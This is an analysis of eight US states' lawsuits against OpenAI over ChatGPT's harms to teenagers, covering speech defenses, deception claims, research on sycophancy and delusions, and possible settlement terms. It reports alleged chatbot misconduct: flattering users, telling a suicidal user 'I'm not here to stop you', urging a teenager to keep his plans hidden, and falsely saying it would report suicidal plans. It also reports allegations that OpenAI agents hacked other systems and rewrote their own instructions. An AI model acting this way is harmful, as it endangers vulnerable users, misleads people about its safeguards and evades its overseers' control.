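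OpenAI's best response is that some of the statements are not commercial speech. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' examples of OpenAI's alleged façade of safety include its nonprofit status, a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app. An age rating in an app store is plainly part of selling the app, but a pledge about research is less clearly commercial, especially if an executive made it during a public debate about the dangers of AI.

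California's highest court took a broad view of commercial speech in 2002. It ruled that the category included Nike's press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories, because Nike was describing its own business to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without resolving it. Courts in the eight states don't have to follow California, but they could use the Nike court's reasoning to treat statements about safety testing as part of OpenAI's marketing.

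The states also complain about warnings OpenAI did not give. A court can usually require a business to disclose plain facts about its product under a more lenient test. A notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes about medicine would probably pass that test. OpenAI could more easily challenge a notice that ChatGPT harms critical thinking, because researchers still disagree about whether it does.

### Why an order to change the answers is harder to defend

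A penalty for a false advertisement doesn't change how ChatGPT works, while an injunction that controls its answers would affect every later conversation. If those answers are speech and the injunction is based on their content, the state would generally have to show that the injunction serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

Preventing teenage suicides is clearly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about how much speech an order restricts. An order not to encourage a minor to commit suicide is narrow, and OpenAI would have trouble explaining what valuable speech the order prevents. An order to stop being agreeable would restrict much harmless conversation, and its vagueness would be a separate First Amendment problem.

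Davila's ruling may help the states win some milder changes. A ChatGPT reminder that draws a teenager back to an old conversation is mainly about timing, like a late-night notification, so a judge could restrict it without deciding what ChatGPT should say. But sycophancy is part of the message itself, so the states cannot easily describe a ban on it as a limit on timing.

Orders that cut off access raise a different concern because they stop people from receiving any answers. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT. She alleged that the chatbot had fed his delusions and he had used it to make dozens of fake psychological reports about her, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when he would consider a longer order,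 as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported.

That order covered one allegedly dangerous person for a few weeks, and OpenAI had already suspended the account. Florida wants to keep every minor in the state off ChatGPT. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media, because it blocked far too much lawful speech. Minors have weaker rights than adults in some settings, but a ban on all of them would still be very hard to justify.

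Florida has made its task harder by asking for a temporary injunction (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). A judge would have to grant it before a trial had established that OpenAI broke the law, when courts are especially reluctant to restrict speech. The judge does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

### Where the October suits stand

The eight suits are in eight county courts, from Phoenix, Arizona, to Mason County, West Virginia. Large passages of the complaints are identical, and the states have the same lawyers, according to Bernard and Hendrix. News coverage through early December mentions no response from OpenAI in any of the eight and no attempt to move them to federal court, though filings in county courts often go unreported.

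A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to move a case to federal court. If the states served OpenAI promptly in October, that period has ended. OpenAI tried to move Florida's earlier suit. Florida called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), and the federal judge sent the case back to state court in September. OpenAI would probably have faced a similar result in the October suits, which also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Trying would still have delayed those suits, since the dispute in Florida took at least two months.

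California has combined many of the private suits against OpenAI in its state courts into one coordinated proceeding. Cases in the courts of different states can't be combined this way, so nine judges, counting Florida's, could reach different conclusions about the same defenses. Texas has also sued in state court. Section 230 and the First Amendment are federal law, so the US Supreme Court could settle a disagreement among the states' highest courts, but that would take years.

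### Does any federal measure override the states' claims?

No federal law passed by early December 2026 blocks these suits. The White House has proposed a single national standard for AI that would override many state laws. It also recommended protecting developers from state liability for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Congress would have to turn these recommendations into law.

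If it did, the states could lose some of their claims about shootings, because a shooter is a third party who used the model unlawfully. The wording would not obviously protect OpenAI from a claim that it lied about its own safety testing, and it doesn't seem to cover harm to a teenager from using ChatGPT lawfully.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and this one targets laws written specifically for AI. Consumer protection laws are poor targets because they apply to every business. Nebraska's design code is more vulnerable because it specifically regulates online services, but the order also directed Trump's advisers to leave child safety laws out of their proposal to Congress.

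The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill would not remove the First Amendment defense, because Congress cannot do that by statute.

COPPA could still limit the states' claims about children's data. It overrides inconsistent state laws, and OpenAI can raise that defense in state court even though it failed to use COPPA to keep Florida's suit in federal court. But the Ninth Circuit held in a case against Google that state-law claims can proceed if the state law forbids the same conduct as COPPA. The states should therefore be safe if they ask OpenAI to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. Demanding the same for 16-year-olds, whom COPPA does not cover,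 would be riskier.

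## What must the states prove about deception and harm?

To win on deception, the states have to show that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, but they don't have to prove that ChatGPT injured anyone. Their unfairness and public nuisance claims require injury, and the evidence for it is less settled. Experiments have found that agreeable chatbots change how people judge themselves and others, but apparently no study has shown that using ChatGPT makes suicide, violence or psychosis more likely.

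### Are OpenAI's safety statements false?

Arkansas alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers while it knew of serious risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Florida's June complaint quotes several of the company's statements, some much easier to check than others.

According to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's website, where the company describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind". Florida responds, "Not so." The state will have trouble proving the slogan false, because almost any serious safety work would make it true.

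OpenAI also says that safety is "core to our mission", which is just as vague. But Florida can counter this claim with an email to OpenAI's board from Jan Leike, who led a team working on the safety of future AI systems. Leike wrote that the company was putting products and revenue first, with "alignment and safety coming third". OpenAI can answer that he left in May 2024 and that the company has changed since. Under Judge Gonzalez Rogers's approach to puffery in the Meta case, the email may matter more than the slogan.

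"ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is easier to check, because "by default" implies that the protection works even if a teenager's parents have done nothing. Alerts to parents can't count as default protection, since a family has to link its accounts first. Levy reported that users under 18 are also supposed to have a parent's permission, but Florida says that nothing stops a child from using the free version without it. An investigator could pose as a 14-year-old, ask a few hundred questions about drugs, dieting and self-harm, and count the answers that break OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI could still defend some failures because "helps" doesn't promise complete protection, just as a seat belt helps keep people safe but doesn't prevent every death.

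Florida's evidence on this point is dated. The state cites *Fake Friend* (2025) by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds and got drug plans, extreme diets and suicide notes. The group judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses harmful, but it collected those responses through OpenAI's interface for developers, not the ChatGPT app. The report also predates OpenAI's parental controls. In October 2026, Common Sense Media found that some of the newer protections did not work as intended, which is closer to the evidence the states need.

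OpenAI's promise about computing power is the easiest statement to check. In July 2023 the company promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Florida's complaint alleges that the team got 1 to 2 percent, mostly on old hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. The company's records would show whether this is true. But OpenAI had given itself four years to keep the promise, and breaking a promise is generally deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it. A parent choosing a homework tool had probably never heard of the promise, so a court might also decide that it wasn't material.

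Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that it tests ChatGPT adequately. The company's preparedness team, which looks for catastrophic risks, later called the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o "squeezed". But the team's tests at the time covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, so a few more weeks of them would not necessarily have revealed how GPT-4o talked to a suicidal 16-year-old. This is a serious problem for any argument that proper testing would have saved Adam Raine, though it does little to weaken the deception claim if OpenAI said its testing was thorough and its own staff thought otherwise.

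ChatGPT has also described its own safety features to users. In 2025 it allegedly told Joshua Enneking that it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans. Florida says it never reported them, and he died by suicide. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Unlike bad advice about drugs, ChatGPT's alleged reply was a statement about the product, and it seems to have been false. The states would still have to persuade a court that a chatbot's reply to one user counts as a statement by the company in the course of trade.

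### What did OpenAI know?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time.

In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because users in a small trial liked it. The company acknowledged that such behavior raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional reliance.

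Florida uses OpenAI's admission about the update to explain what happened to Adam Raine and Allan Brooks, but the dates don't fit. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, and Brooks's long conversation about mathematics took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. This doesn't help OpenAI much, because if 91 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks were flattering after the withdrawal, removing the update did not fix the problem.

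OpenAI published more evidence of what it knew later that year. In August, on the day Raine's parents sued, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. On 27 October it estimated how many of its users showed signs of serious distress in a given week:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, if ChatGPT had 800 million |
|---|---|---|
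| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. It also reported that its latest model behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version, which it had offered since August. By OpenAI's own standards, the previous version fell short in almost a quarter of these conversations.

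Given these estimates, OpenAI could not say after October 2025 that it was unaware that very large numbers of people in danger were confiding in ChatGPT. But the estimates don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, or that its users are at higher risk than anyone else. The weekly figure of 0.15 percent would remain 0.15 percent over a year if it counted the same people every week, but would add up to 7.8 percent if it counted different people each time. About 1.4 percent of American adults make a suicide plan in a given year, which falls within that range, so the risk to ChatGPT's users could be lower or higher than average.

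### Do OpenAI's published warnings protect it?

OpenAI has disclosed many of the risks that the states accuse it of hiding. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 said the model might give "advice on committing crimes" in response to unsafe requests. The August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model's risks and test results, discussed users becoming emotionally reliant on the model. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes.

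Each warning helps both sides. Florida quotes the GPT-4 report to prove that OpenAI has known of the danger since 2023, but OpenAI can quote the same sentence to prove that it disclosed the danger publicly. That should help the company most against the claim that it concealed risks, since a company that wanted to hide a risk would be unlikely to publish it. It should help especially in Iowa, which requires proof of intent for omissions.

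The warnings are a weaker defense against a claim that an advertisement is misleading. Courts generally consider the overall impression that an advertisement leaves on an ordinary consumer, and very few parents read system cards. A notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" is also likely to make readers think of a wrong date in a history essay rather than a chatbot helping a teenager write a suicide note. Florida complains that OpenAI's ads for uses such as health care don't mention mistakes.

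OpenAI described the weakness of its safeguards in long conversations in August 2025, four months after Raine's death. That warning could protect the company from a claim about what it told parents in 2026, but not from a claim about what it told them in early 2025.

### What have studies found about chatbots and harm?

The states' main theory is that constant agreement harms people. The most direct support is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were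 more willing to use it again.

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the sycophantic version, the sycophancy very likely caused the difference. The result fits the states' claim that the design is good for business and bad for users. But the conversations were short, and the researchers measured what participants thought and intended, not what they did afterward. Becoming more stubborn about an argument with a friend is also a much smaller harm than the ones in the complaints.

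The largest experiment on loneliness and dependence had a less clear result. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that the format and type of conversation had small, mixed effects. Personal conversations, for example, slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

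Florida cites a different finding from the same study, that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT for longer. The study also included no teenagers and no group that went without a chatbot. OpenAI can fairly say that the study doesn't prove ChatGPT causes loneliness. The states can reply that even a correlation gave the company a reason to investigate its heaviest users.

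Evidence about teenagers is weaker. Florida cites *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a Drexel University study. Mohammad Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) analyzed 318 Reddit posts and found all six components of behavioral addiction in teenagers' accounts of their chatbot use. The posts came from a forum about Character.AI, not ChatGPT, and teenagers who write about being unable to stop are not typical users. The study is good evidence that some teenagers experience their use as an addiction, but it can't show how many.

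Research on chatbots and delusions relies mostly on simulations. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations in which a user becomes steadily more delusional. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and in 40 percent of the conversations they offered none. The script continued regardless of the model's replies, whereas a real person might have listened to an objection.

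In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analyzed more than 390,000 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Chatbots' claims to be sentient, and declarations of romantic interest by users and chatbots, were much more common in longer conversations. This is consistent with what OpenAI said about its safeguards weakening over time, although delusions could also make conversations longer. Because the researchers looked only at people who reported harm, the study can't show how common such cases are.

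Chatbots handle single questions about suicide better than long conversations. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate how risky 30 questions were to answer, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT never directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. The study did not test long conversations, where OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards are weaker.

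Florida also cites a simulation by Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist, in which 90 percent of chatbots (nine of the ten tested) supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month. Clark's sample focused on products that offer therapy or companionship.

The best study of AI medical advice is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then judged what was wrong and where to seek care. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People using the models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, worse than a control group that used whatever sources they liked, mostly search engines. The people using AI were also no better than the control group at judging how urgently to seek care.

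This result helps the states on both deception and harm. If OpenAI's advertising implies that ChatGPT helps ordinary people manage their health, the trial is good evidence against that claim, because people identified conditions less well with AI than without it. It also suggests that relying on a chatbot can leave people worse informed than a search engine would. But the participants judged written cases, not their own illnesses, so the trial did not measure any injury. The trial also used 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

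A judge deciding whether ChatGPT is unfair also has to consider its benefits. In a trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) found that four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression by about half, considerably more than in a group on a waiting list. Therabot's developers built it for treatment, and staff monitored its messages, so OpenAI can't claim the same benefit for ChatGPT. But the trial makes it hard to argue that emotional conversations with a chatbot are always harmful. It may also help the states, because it suggests a safer design is possible.

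### Were the victims already in crisis?

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that OpenAI will argue that the people in the complaints were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. The company has already made this argument against Raine's parents. It said their son had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used the product.

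The argument is reasonable. People who are thinking about suicide may talk to ChatGPT because they feel they can't tell anyone else, so some of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide even if it answered perfectly. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to blame a company for a suicide because they often regard it as the person's own act. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose case Florida describes, told ChatGPT that he had a gun and had already written a note.

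The states have not had to respond in court yet, but Iowa's complaint accuses ChatGPT of preying on the vulnerable, as Levy reported, so it treats a user's fragile state as part of the accusation. Similarly, under personal injury law, a careless driver can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the pedestrian's brittle bones, although the driver must still have made the injury worse.

The details of the conversations therefore matter. ChatGPT allegedly told Shamblin, "I'm not here to stop you." When Raine wanted someone to discover his plans, it allegedly asked him to keep them hidden and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." If a parent would otherwise have discovered those plans, ChatGPT may have removed the best chance of saving him, however long he had been ill. This argument is stronger than the claim that ChatGPT gave him the idea.

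OpenAI's argument is weakest in cases like Brooks's. He reportedly had no history of mental illness, and he came to ChatGPT with a question about mathematics. He is also alive and can testify about what he believed and why.

### Which claims need proof of causation?

Causation can mean two things in these cases. General causation asks whether ChatGPT's design can cause a type of injury at all, and specific causation asks whether it injured a particular person. The states' claims differ in how much of either they require:

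| Claim | What the state must prove about injury |
|---|---|
| Deception | Usually nothing, if the statement could mislead consumers about something material |
| Unlawful collection of children's data | Usually nothing beyond the collection itself |
| Unfairness | General causation: the practice causes substantial injury to consumers |
| Public nuisance | ChatGPT contributes substantially to a harm that the public shares |
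| Negligence and product liability (Florida) | General and specific causation for the injuries in question |
| Restitution | Consumers lost money because of the practice |

*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the October suits include public nuisance claims as well as consumer protection claims. New Mexico won its nuisance claim against Meta with a statistical estimate of how many teenagers social media had harmed. Nobody seems to have produced an equivalent estimate for ChatGPT in any state.

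The data claims are easier to prove. Arkansas relies on a separate children's privacy statute and says OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it for too long, Stan reported. Arkansas can win that claim without showing that ChatGPT harmed any child.

Injury can still affect how much a state wins. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. It could prove the violations behind the first amount from OpenAI's statements, but for the second it would have to show who was hurt. A judge is also more likely to order major changes to ChatGPT if the state shows that people are in danger. So the states will probably present evidence of harm at trial even where the law doesn't require it.

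### Chat logs and internal research

Meta's internal surveys covered very large numbers of users. They could show that more than a quarter of Instagram users had recently seen bullying, but not what any one teenager saw or how she reacted. The states have the opposite problem with ChatGPT, because a chat log records every word a user and the chatbot exchanged, often with the time, but contains no information about the hundreds of millions of people whose conversations went well.

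Lawyers can also choose which messages to show from the same conversations. Raine's parents emphasize messages in which ChatGPT helped him plan, while OpenAI emphasizes the more than 100 times it says the chatbot told him to get help. A jury would have to read much more of the log to decide whether ChatGPT mostly steered him toward help or mentioned a helpline and then carried on.

The Washington Post analyzed a larger collection of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot said yes about ten times as often as no. Users had made those conversations public, so they may not be typical, and many of the yeses were presumably correct answers to harmless questions.

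The states could get better evidence from OpenAI itself, through New York's subpoena or in discovery. The records of the April 2025 update are an obvious place to start. If those records show that staff knew the model's flattery was risky and released the update because users came back more often, they would resemble Meta's Project Daisy documents on like counts.

The states could also ask for a random sample of conversations. In the copyright suit The New York Times and other publishers filed against OpenAI, a federal court ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. If only one in 10,000 involved a user in crisis, experts would have 2,000 conversations to grade. They could estimate how often ChatGPT responds dangerously and compare the result with what OpenAI told parents.

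## Could the terms of the Meta settlement be applied to ChatGPT?

Most of the settlement's terms could be applied to ChatGPT, but they would help its users less than Instagram's. The terms mainly limit when and for how long teenagers can use an app, and OpenAI's figures show that teenagers spend little time on ChatGPT. The October suits are mostly about what the chatbot writes, and some of the alleged victims are adults, whom Meta's terms hardly protect. A settlement with OpenAI would therefore need new terms about how ChatGPT behaves in conversation.

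### The chatbot exclusion

About $5 billion of the Meta settlement depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar limits. The settlement mentions chatbots only in its definition of a new rival, which excludes services whose primary function is AI features or chatbots.

Meta therefore owes the states the contingent payments if Snap, TikTok and YouTube meet the conditions, whatever OpenAI does. ChatGPT's exclusion probably also gives the states more freedom in dealing with OpenAI. They promised to loosen Meta's terms if they gave a rival more lenient ones, so if OpenAI counted as a rival, a lenient deal on ChatGPT could weaken the limits on Instagram.

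The exclusion gives OpenAI no legal protection. The states gave up claims against Meta, and the definition only determines which companies count as Meta's competitors. OpenAI could still argue that the states treated chatbots as a different kind of product. But on the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

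ChatGPT might not have made the list anyway. To be added, a new rival needs at least 5 million American teenage users a month, and they must spend an average of 30 minutes a day on it. ChatGPT almost certainly has enough teenage users, but OpenAI says they average under 15 minutes. The exclusion probably matters more for companion chatbots, which tend to hold people's attention for longer.

### What ChatGPT for Teens already does

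OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, eight days before the Meta settlement. The company automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It has stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. It also has a Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer, and reminders that direct teenagers to that mode when they seem to be taking shortcuts with homework.

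OpenAI's rules for users under 18 also cover relationships. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

Several of these features resemble terms in the Meta settlement:

| Term in the Meta settlement | Closest thing OpenAI offers | What a court order could add |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | Break reminders | A fixed limit on the day or on a single conversation |
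| Night block | Quiet Hours, if a parent with a linked account sets them | Quiet Hours by default |
| Age checks with maximum error rates | Software that estimates age | Maximum error rates and annual tests |
| Notices to parents | Alerts to parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations | Deadlines for sending them |
| Independent auditor | Under-18 test results that OpenAI publishes | Tests that someone else designs and grades |
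| Ban on misleading claims about safety features | No special commitment | A ban that also covers claims about testing |

A consent judgment would make the protections harder to remove, because a judge could punish OpenAI for breaking it, whereas OpenAI can drop a voluntary feature at any time. It could also turn OpenAI's intentions into duties. When the company says ChatGPT "should not" encourage dependence, it describes how it wants the model to behave, so the statement can be true even if a teenager becomes dependent. If OpenAI instead promised in the judgment that ChatGPT would pass a specified test, the states could enforce that promise.

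States have some reason to want more than OpenAI's intentions. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* points out that the safeguards can't guarantee that every response will be appropriate. Fortune reported that Common Sense Media has urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers.

### Time limits and night blocks

A two-hour limit would rarely affect the average teenager, who uses ChatGPT for less than an eighth of that time, but it could affect the heaviest users. If one teenager in 20 spent two and a half hours a day on ChatGPT and the other 19 spent about eight minutes each, the average would be about 15 minutes. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with many teenagers exceeding Meta's limit, although it does not show that they do.

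The heaviest users may also face the most danger, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But a daily limit is a crude response. A student could reach a two-hour limit through six separate homework sessions, while another teenager could spend 100 minutes in one conversation about suicide and stay under it. The states could instead require a second system to check any conversation longer than, say, 50 messages for signs of danger.

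States would also have to rewrite the exemptions in the Meta settlement. Its daily limit and night block do not apply to messages, because the states wanted to restrict the feed without cutting teenagers off from their friends. ChatGPT consists almost entirely of messages, so copying the terms word for word might restrict nothing.

A night block looks more useful than a daily limit because it would affect a teenager who talks to ChatGPT for only ten minutes at two in the morning. OpenAI has already built Quiet Hours and would only have to turn them on by default. The danger is that a teenager in crisis would get no reply, whereas one blocked by Instagram can still message a friend. ChatGPT's block would therefore at least need to show a crisis line and a button to contact it.

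### Age checks

Meta must check the age of every user in the participating states and keep its errors below fixed limits. OpenAI estimates ages too, but its August announcement gives no error rate. An order could require OpenAI to measure its error rate and keep it below a maximum. The order would also have to cover people who use ChatGPT without logging in, which OpenAI has allowed since 2024. The simplest rule would be to give all of them the teenage version.

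Meta's settlement depends on checks of users' ages and of who their parents are that "nobody has figured out how to make work", according to Citizen Digital's *Meta's teen safety deal runs into an unsolved problem* (2026). A teenager with a second email address can try to get around parental controls by posing as their own parent.

The privacy risk could be greater for ChatGPT than for Instagram. If OpenAI had to check identity documents, it could connect a person's legal name to conversations about an illness, a debt or an abortion. EFF notes that nothing in the Meta settlement stops attorneys general from seeking users' information for their own law enforcement purposes. Arkansas and Montana also accuse OpenAI of collecting minors' data unlawfully, Stanciuc reported. They would be in an awkward position if they demanded that the company collect face scans too, unless they also set a short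 deadline for deleting them.

### Alerts to parents

Meta must tell supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or eating disorders. It can do much of this by matching searches against a list of words. To meet a similar requirement, ChatGPT would have to distinguish a teenager planning suicide from one writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

Even a good detector would produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of all users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Suppose the rate is the same among teenagers, and that software catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million teenagers, it would correctly flag 1,350 and wrongly flag almost 10,000, so only about one alert in eight would be right.

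A person needs to review the conversation before OpenAI contacts a family. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in 2025, it said trained staff would do this. A settlement could limit how long the review takes, since an alert that arrives the next day may be too late.

Parents with linked accounts still can't read their children's private chats, according to *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* (Ticong, 2026). OpenAI also says it limits what its alerts reveal. That seems wise, because a teenager may be confiding in ChatGPT about the parent who would receive the alert. The states could require an alternative to alerting the parent in those cases, such as a referral to a counselor.

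### The auditor and safety claims

Meta's auditor can open a teenager's account and see whether Instagram hides like counts. An auditor of ChatGPT would have to run thousands of test conversations on each new version of the model before OpenAI released it. An annual report would be too slow to catch a version like the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

OpenAI has begun publishing results from tests of how its models treat users under 18, which an auditor could use as a starting point. The subjects OpenAI lists include self-harm, violence and sexual content, but not emotional dependence or delusions, two of the main concerns in the October suits. The auditor should write some of the test conversations and keep them secret, because a company can train a model to do well on conversations the company has already seen.

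The Meta settlement bans misleading claims only about how well safety features for teenagers work, so a settlement with OpenAI would need a wider ban. The Meta wording would probably cover OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT for Teens provides "stronger built-in safety protections", but it might not cover a claim that the company tests its models thoroughly, even though the states accuse OpenAI of exaggerating its testing. The Meta settlement also excludes compliance with the ban from the auditor's review. The states should resist that exclusion with OpenAI, because the auditor's test results would be the best evidence of whether the company's claims were true.

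A settlement should also cover what ChatGPT tells users about its safeguards. Florida alleges that ChatGPT falsely told Joshua Enneking it would report his suicidal plans to the authorities. OpenAI can't guarantee that a chatbot will never make such a mistake, but it could agree to test ChatGPT on questions about its safety features and correct the errors.

### Duties Meta's settlement lacks

Tests of long conversations would probably be the most valuable addition. If ChatGPT responded acceptably to 99 percent of a troubled teenager's messages, and each failure were independent of the others, a 100-message conversation would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one bad reply. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true figure would differ. A settlement with OpenAI should therefore set a maximum failure rate for whole conversations and require testers to compare the last replies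 with the first to see whether the safeguards weaken.

The states could start with New Mexico's order against Meta, which bars romantic or sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, as a model for limits on simulated intimacy. Gioino reported that Torrez, who won that order, was already drafting state legislation on chatbots in August, so he apparently did not think court orders were enough. OpenAI's own rules go further than his order by also covering emotional dependence. The states could ask OpenAI to make those rules binding, and OpenAI would have difficulty calling its own published rules unreasonable. Meta similarly agreed to keep enforcing some of its existing content rules.

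A settlement with OpenAI could borrow terms on how ChatGPT responds to users in crisis from California's SB 243, in force since January 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users, including by referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they made. The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so it may well apply to ChatGPT.

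Its other protections are weaker. At least every three hours of continuous use, operators must remind minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day would never see that reminder. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have kept children off companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He feared it would amount to a ban for minors.

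Requiring ChatGPT to refer people to help would not be enough by itself, because a chatbot can recommend help and still assist with a suicide plan, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine. A settlement would also need to specify what ChatGPT does after the referral. For example, it could forbid the chatbot to discuss suicide methods for the rest of the conversation or to discourage the user from telling someone.

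These duties should also apply to adults. Stein-Erik Soelberg and Allan Brooks were adults, so ChatGPT for Teens would not have protected them. Adults have a stronger claim than teenagers to hold whatever conversations they like, so a ban on romantic roleplay would be difficult to justify for them. Testing whether ChatGPT endorses delusions would restrict adults much less, since few want a chatbot to confirm false beliefs, such as that their mother is poisoning them.

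### The request to restrict self-improving models

Nothing in the Meta settlement resembles the request to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. Meta agreed to change products people were already using, whereas this request would control research on products that may never go on sale.

A judge could not simply adopt that wording. Court rules generally require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, and neither "self-improving" nor "aligned" has an agreed meaning. AI companies already use models to write code and help train other models, so a broad reading could stop much of OpenAI's research.

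A narrower order could bar OpenAI from letting a model change its own code or training without a person's approval. It could also keep such a model off outside networks until an independent evaluator had tested whether it stayed within its instructions. These terms would address the states' allegations that OpenAI's models hacked into other companies and wrote themselves new instructions, and an auditor could check whether OpenAI complied.

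Consumer protection law would still be an awkward basis for an order banning research. If OpenAI misled consumers about its testing, a judge could make it stop the claims or carry out the testing it had advertised. Courts can go somewhat beyond the original violation to prevent a similar one, but a ban on research would have little to do with false advertising.

Public nuisance law fits better, and the states accuse OpenAI of creating a nuisance. They say its agents hacked government systems as well as companies, according to Stanciuc. But judges are more comfortable ending an existing nuisance than preventing a possible one. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid refused to fund a 15-year program because it would treat harms that had not happened yet. Idaho, which warns of the collapse of civilization, is asking a judge to consider harms much further in the future.

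Geography is another obstacle. OpenAI can give teenagers in Idaho different settings from teenagers in Oregon, but limits on how it develops a model would affect users in every state. In 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. OpenAI would probably argue that an Idaho judge has no authority to supervise research in San Francisco.

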